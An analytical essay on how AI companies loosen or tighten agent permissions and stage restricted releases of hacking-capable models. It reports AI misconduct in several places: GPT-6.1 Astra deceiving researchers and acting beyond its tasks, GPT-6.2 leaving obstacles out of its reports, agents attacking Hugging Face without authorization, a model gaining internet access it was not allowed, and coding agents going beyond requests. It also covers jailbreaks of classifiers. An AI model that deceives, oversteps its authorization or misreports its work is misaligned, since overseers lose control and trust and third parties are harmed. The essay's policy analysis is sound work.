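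In the weeks after the October announcement, Anthropic loosened some permissions and tightened others. According to the release notes for October 30 to November 10 (Anthropic, 2026), a session in its desktop app can now send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user, up from 10. Anthropic also let add-ons that Claude writes start without asking in auto and bypass modes, and made automated approval the default for new agents that people build with one of its tools. To tighten permissions, it added a setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from changing anything outside the folders Claude is working in. In some setups where the automated check can't reach Anthropic's servers, actions now wait for the user or fail.

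On November 3 Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before Claude sent the user's account email address over the network. On November 9 it replaced the prompt with an outright refusal that covers far fewer commands, so that other work would no longer be interrupted. Users notice the interruption from each new prompt immediately, while the harm it prevents is rare and usually invisible.

Counting these changes wouldn't show which way permissions are moving overall, because some matter far more than others. Most users, like Volokh's busy voters, couldn't keep track of them anyway. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, Ganglani (2026) complained in late November that almost nobody had noticed auto mode becoming the default on every plan. Anthropic had said in August that it intended to make this change, but users who missed the announcement could have learned of it only from the documentation or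 the agent's behavior.

### What other companies did

OpenAI gave more people access to an agent and, at the same time, made it ask for permission less often. Its "dots", launched in late September 2026, are agents that have their own cloud computers, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan and to paying users in Europe who hadn't had access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI said a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but would still check before important actions. A permission given once can thus gradually become a standing one, as it did in Claude Code, but here the agent judges how far the earlier permission extends.

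Microsoft's GitHub made an option similar to auto mode generally available in its Copilot coding agent on October 26. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that an AI model approves clearly safe requests and leaves the rest for a person. Employers can forbid the setting that allows everything and still permit the assisted one, which is a more dependable way to stop at a middle option than hoping people will prefer it. This resembles Volokh's advice to gun owners, since an employer who has already ruled out allowing everything has less to fear from loosening the assisted setting.

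Microsoft announced controls on October 19 that would let a company narrow an agent's permissions during a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains that an agent that had come across suspicious material could keep its permission to read data but lose its permission to change it. The company could also require a person to approve a consequential action, or stop the agent altogether. An agent could never have more authority than the employee responsible for it. If a company can narrow permissions as easily as it widens them, granting a broad permission is less of a commitment, which might make people more willing to grant it.

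In November Google set rules for other companies' agents that connect to Workspace services such as Gmail and Drive. The approved connections require the user to confirm sensitive operations such as sending email, changing who can see a file or making bulk edits. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* reports that Google will start enforcing the use of these connections on February 1, 2027. Each agent also needs its own identity, so administrators can tell it apart from ordinary software and cut off its access.

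Anthropic can change the default in Claude Code, and a user can turn the prompts off, but neither can remove a confirmation that Google requires before an agent sends email through Gmail. Google can still change its rule, and because it also makes agents, it has a commercial interest in how its competitors' agents work. Users could also start approving the confirmations out of habit if they appear too often, but people send email and share files less often than a coding agent runs commands.

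### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers decide how independent an agent is, so agents need not become more independent as they become more capable. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without involving the user. By this definition, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. A weak agent that does simple calculations unattended can have a lot.

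The essay distinguishes five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent takes the lead, and an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. Auto mode makes the user roughly an approver rather than an observer, because the user can still interrupt and redirect Claude.

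Experiments suggest that an agent's design has a large effect of its own on how often it goes beyond the user's request. A study called *Overeager Coding Agents* analyzed about 7,500 runs of four coding agents with six underlying models, according to Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*. OpenHands, an agent designed around asking permission, went beyond the request in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three, including Claude Code. In one comparison, removing a sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0 to 17.1 percent. Changing the model within the same product also changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

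Improvements in its models didn't force Anthropic to change its default. It could have kept manual approval and asked less often, for example only about plans and irreversible actions. But developers don't fully control an agent's autonomy. Anthropic made manual approval the default, and many users overrode it with standing approvals and bypass mode. The essay leaves open how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping."

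It also proposes that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent stays within that level, and would need a new certificate after changing the agent's tools or the setting where it works. If a certificate had limited Claude Code to a lower level than auto mode requires, Anthropic would have needed the certifier's approval to change the default in August. It would also have had to remove bypass mode from the certified product. Programmers who wanted to work without checks could have moved to an uncertified agent, unless their employers or customers insisted on a certificate.

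## Restricted releases of powerful AI models

Users of Claude Code can turn off its permission prompts, but they can't give themselves access to a model that Anthropic is withholding. A company that restricts a release also decides when to relax the restriction, unless a government intervenes.

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that maintain or defend critical software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it could help defenders fix them or attackers break in. The announcement raised fears that AI could hack software before anyone had secured it, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

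On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In its tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to get around them.

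If the first step is vetted access to a model of this class and the next is public access to one, Anthropic took the next step in June, about two months after the first. If the next step is public access to the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic still hadn't taken it by early December.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, three days after the public release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States and would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

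The administration said it feared that hostile users would "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic had offered outside testers a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any forbidden request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent them all. The government therefore had some reason to worry, though a ban on foreigners doesn't stop hostile Americans from jailbreaking the models.

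The controls look like backlash. Vetted users had been working with Mythos Preview for two months without a ban, and the ban came within days of the public release. (Anthropic released Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, so the timing alone can't show which of them alarmed the government.)

The ban also affected people who had wanted only restricted access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers kept Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, but that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. If the public release did provoke the controls, it led some defenders to lose the restricted access they already had.

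The version with fewer safeguards unexpectedly came back first. In late June the government authorized limited use of Mythos 5, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use it again. Fable 5 returned to the public after the government lifted the controls on June 30. This order makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about what it would refuse to do, and it suggests that vetted access is easier to defend politically than a public release with strong safeguards.

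Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most powerful models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. None of these terms limits who may use Fable 5. Two more versions of Fable had come out by November.

Like most of the reactions to same-sex marriage rulings, this one briefly delayed the change but didn't prevent it. It probably gave the government more influence over later releases, but the government already had some. When Anthropic launched the models on June 9, it was already consulting the government about who else should get Mythos 5. Bove also points out that the government could turn the models off again. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to avoid a second ban,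 and this could have made it more cautious in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Who can use the version with fewer safeguards

After the controls ended, Anthropic expanded access for vetted users. In August it built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning customers' code (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it merged Project Glasswing with a program that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. The merged program has three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026).

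The last column of the table shows how Claude Opus 5.5 did on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for different levels of access.

| Access | Who can get it | Work it allows | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special access | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also analyzing malware, investigating incidents and confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
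| Red Team | Organizations only | Also simulated attacks on systems they are authorized to test | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Also testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | – |

The jump in risk comes between Defense and Red Team access. Anthropic expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for the Defense tier, where it can still block most attempts to run an attack from start to finish. A Red Team user who is dishonest or whose login is stolen can do much more damage.

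Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the current restricted model, on November 9 alongside Fable 5.2 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for access. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use it through Claude Security without joining the verification program (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). At the end of November, verified American public-sector security teams got access through Amazon's cloud service for government (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

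Vetted access began with a small group of partners and is now open to any organization that can pass the checks. It also covers customers of a scanning product, who don't have to pass them. The product presumably gives these customers less freedom than direct access to the model would, because it looks for flaws in code and tracks whether they have been fixed.

### Whether the restricted release led to the public one

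When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said it hoped to give everyone Mythos-level abilities once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By that account, the restricted release was a planned stage, and the public release can be explained without a slippery slope. As with Canada's 2016 law on assisted dying, the people who took the first step expected to go further.

A plan can still depend on how its first stage goes. The Glasswing partners showed that the model was useful to defenders, and Anthropic cited their work when it launched Fable 5. If they had found little, or if one of them had misused the model, Anthropic might have waited longer. The restricted release may also have created demand among organizations left out, since they knew others had a tool that could find flaws in their software.

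The effect depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that it would have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and a 60 percent chance that it would have waited until June for better safeguards. The restricted release then cut the chance of public access by the end of April from 40 percent to zero, but it only delayed access, because the chance by the end of June was 100 percent either way. Now suppose that without Glasswing, Anthropic would have kept the model inside the company for a year. The restricted release may well have brought public access forward, because Anthropic gained customers, revenue and experience from it.

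The first alternative seems less likely than the second, because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without new safeguards. But a company that believes it has the world's best model, and has competitors close behind, was unlikely to keep it private for long.

Anthropic's condition for going further was also weaker than it sounds, because the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In February it had already dropped its pledge to pause development. In June it wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." A reader who feared public access in April could take some comfort from those safeguards, because they made the release milder than the one they had feared. But they had no way to hold Anthropic to its condition, and the government, which did intervene, disagreed with the company's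 judgment within three days.

### Vetted access as a pressure valve

Giving some users access could instead help the restriction on everyone else last. Security professionals have the strongest claim to a model without cyber safeguards, because those safeguards block their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work. If professionals had no other way to get a capable model, they would be the most persuasive critics of the blocks, but once Anthropic has vetted them and given them access, they have little reason to object.

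Vetted defenders may even come to prefer the restriction. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own systems is better off if attackers don't have it. These defenders could therefore act like the groups that block wider free trade in Levy's model. Their opposition to a public release would be influential, since they know the most about what the model can do.

Some security researchers are dissatisfied, however. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports a complaint that the limits on the defenders' tier of OpenAI's similar program put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's rules also exclude some people with good claims, because individual researchers can't get Red Team access however skilled they are. Wherever a company draws the line,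 the people just outside it can object, as they can to Rizzo and Whitman's IQ cutoff.

Ordinary users create another kind of pressure when classifiers block harmless requests, and Anthropic has tried to reduce it. In early testing, the company recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. It says the safeguards are as robust as before.

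The number of blocks can't show whether that is true. Suppose the older model blocked 1,000 cybersecurity requests, 100 of them from attackers, and the newer one blocks 400. If Anthropic removed only false alarms, the new model still blocks all 100 requests from attackers but annoys far fewer people. They would have less reason to want the safeguards gone, which would help the restriction last. If Anthropic instead loosened the classifiers so that blocks fell by the same proportion for attackers and everyone else, the new model blocks 40 requests from attackers and lets 60 through. That would be a move toward B, even though users would experience it as better service. To tell the two cases apart, someone outside the company would need to know what share of known attacks each version blocks.

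The way Fable routes cybersecurity requests favors Anthropic's account. When Fable 5 came out, the classifiers passed both biology and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 passes biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. So although the company has made the public version more helpful in several ways, it hasn't upgraded the model that answers requests for help with hacking.

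### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement without a long restricted release. In August it split Daybreak, its program for security partners, into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

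Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT users would get the model "over the coming days." It therefore planned to limit access to selected organizations for days, compared with about two months for Mythos. Axios reported that the company would limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

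OpenAI, which was in a similar position to Anthropic, released Astra to the public without a restricted stage like Glasswing. This is some evidence against the idea that Glasswing caused the release of Fable 5. It isn't strong evidence, because OpenAI launched Astra three months after Fable 5 and could already see how customers and the government had reacted to a powerful public model with its cyber abilities blocked. Anthropic's earlier release may have made OpenAI's easier.

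In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a separate model for security work, which the company released first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak's higher tier. The company says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. Using a separate model makes a restriction somewhat harder to get around. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so someone who got past Fable's classifiers could reach most of what Mythos can do. Someone who got past Astra's safeguards would still not have GPT‑6 Cyber, although they would have a model that OpenAI itself rates as Critical.

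In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more gently, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

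Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra (Mint, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). So the public lost one version of Astra but waited only a few extra weeks for a better one. It is unclear how much the wait achieved. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1. Because this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1.

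### OpenAI's pauses in training

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization during a test. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it was preparing for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

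OpenAI built a new test based on the July incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But this good result evidently hadn't prepared OpenAI for the next incident. On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, one of its research models gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

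The company then paused training of its most capable models and much of its own use of them. It resumed both after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it tested its defenses and fixed the weaknesses it found. All of these training pauses have now ended.

OpenAI had said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Like Anthropic, it judged for itself whether it had met its own condition. Outsiders could check only part of this. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according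 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The September pause did leave a restriction in place after training resumed: OpenAI barred the models from the internet during training. Making such a rule permanent is probably more useful than pausing for a few extra days, because the rule affects every later training run. It is also more likely to survive, because the company can accept it more easily when training is allowed to continue.

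A pause might also weaken demand for stricter outside limits by showing that the company can control itself. One company's 11-day pause probably has much less effect than the industry-wide programs that Malhotra and his colleagues tested, especially when an alarming incident prompted it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which gives each of them a reason to want outside rules.

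### Telling a delay from a lasting restriction

In early December, the restriction on Mythos's hacking abilities was eight months old. It had stayed in place through a public release, a government ban and two new versions of the model. That record is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic never promised to lift the restriction by a certain date and nobody has yet forced it to choose between keeping and lifting it. The 14-day limit on embryo research was similarly untested until 2016.

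The restriction has also changed form. In April, people outside the vetted group couldn't use the model. Since June they have had access to it, and only the classifiers keep them from using its hacking abilities. Classifiers are now also the only such barrier on Anthropic's less powerful models. On a test of finding 1,829 known flaws, the publicly available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations could use, scored 78.3 percent. If the classifiers fail, many people will have abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for a few.

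If a model is restricted so that defenders can fix their software first, the restriction may only need to be temporary. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But finding a flaw does not help defenders until someone fixes it, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

Better models also find flaws that earlier ones missed. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a company's software and the company fixes 100 a month. After two months 800 remain, and after eight months 200 remain, so a long delay helps much more than a short one. If a new model then finds another 1,000, the company is almost back where it started. Something similar is happening at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One of its engineers said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2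 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of the version before it.

Anthropic has a continuing reason to give each new model to defenders first, and there is no obvious point at which defenders will have finished. It has less reason to keep restricting an older ability once attackers can get it elsewhere. If an open-weight model without safeguards could do what Mythos Preview did in April, blocking those tasks in Fable would mainly inconvenience defenders who hadn't been vetted. Anthropic will most likely always restrict the newest abilities and stop restricting each older set after a while. People who fear the spread of any particular ability would then get only a delay, even if the vetting program lasts for many years.
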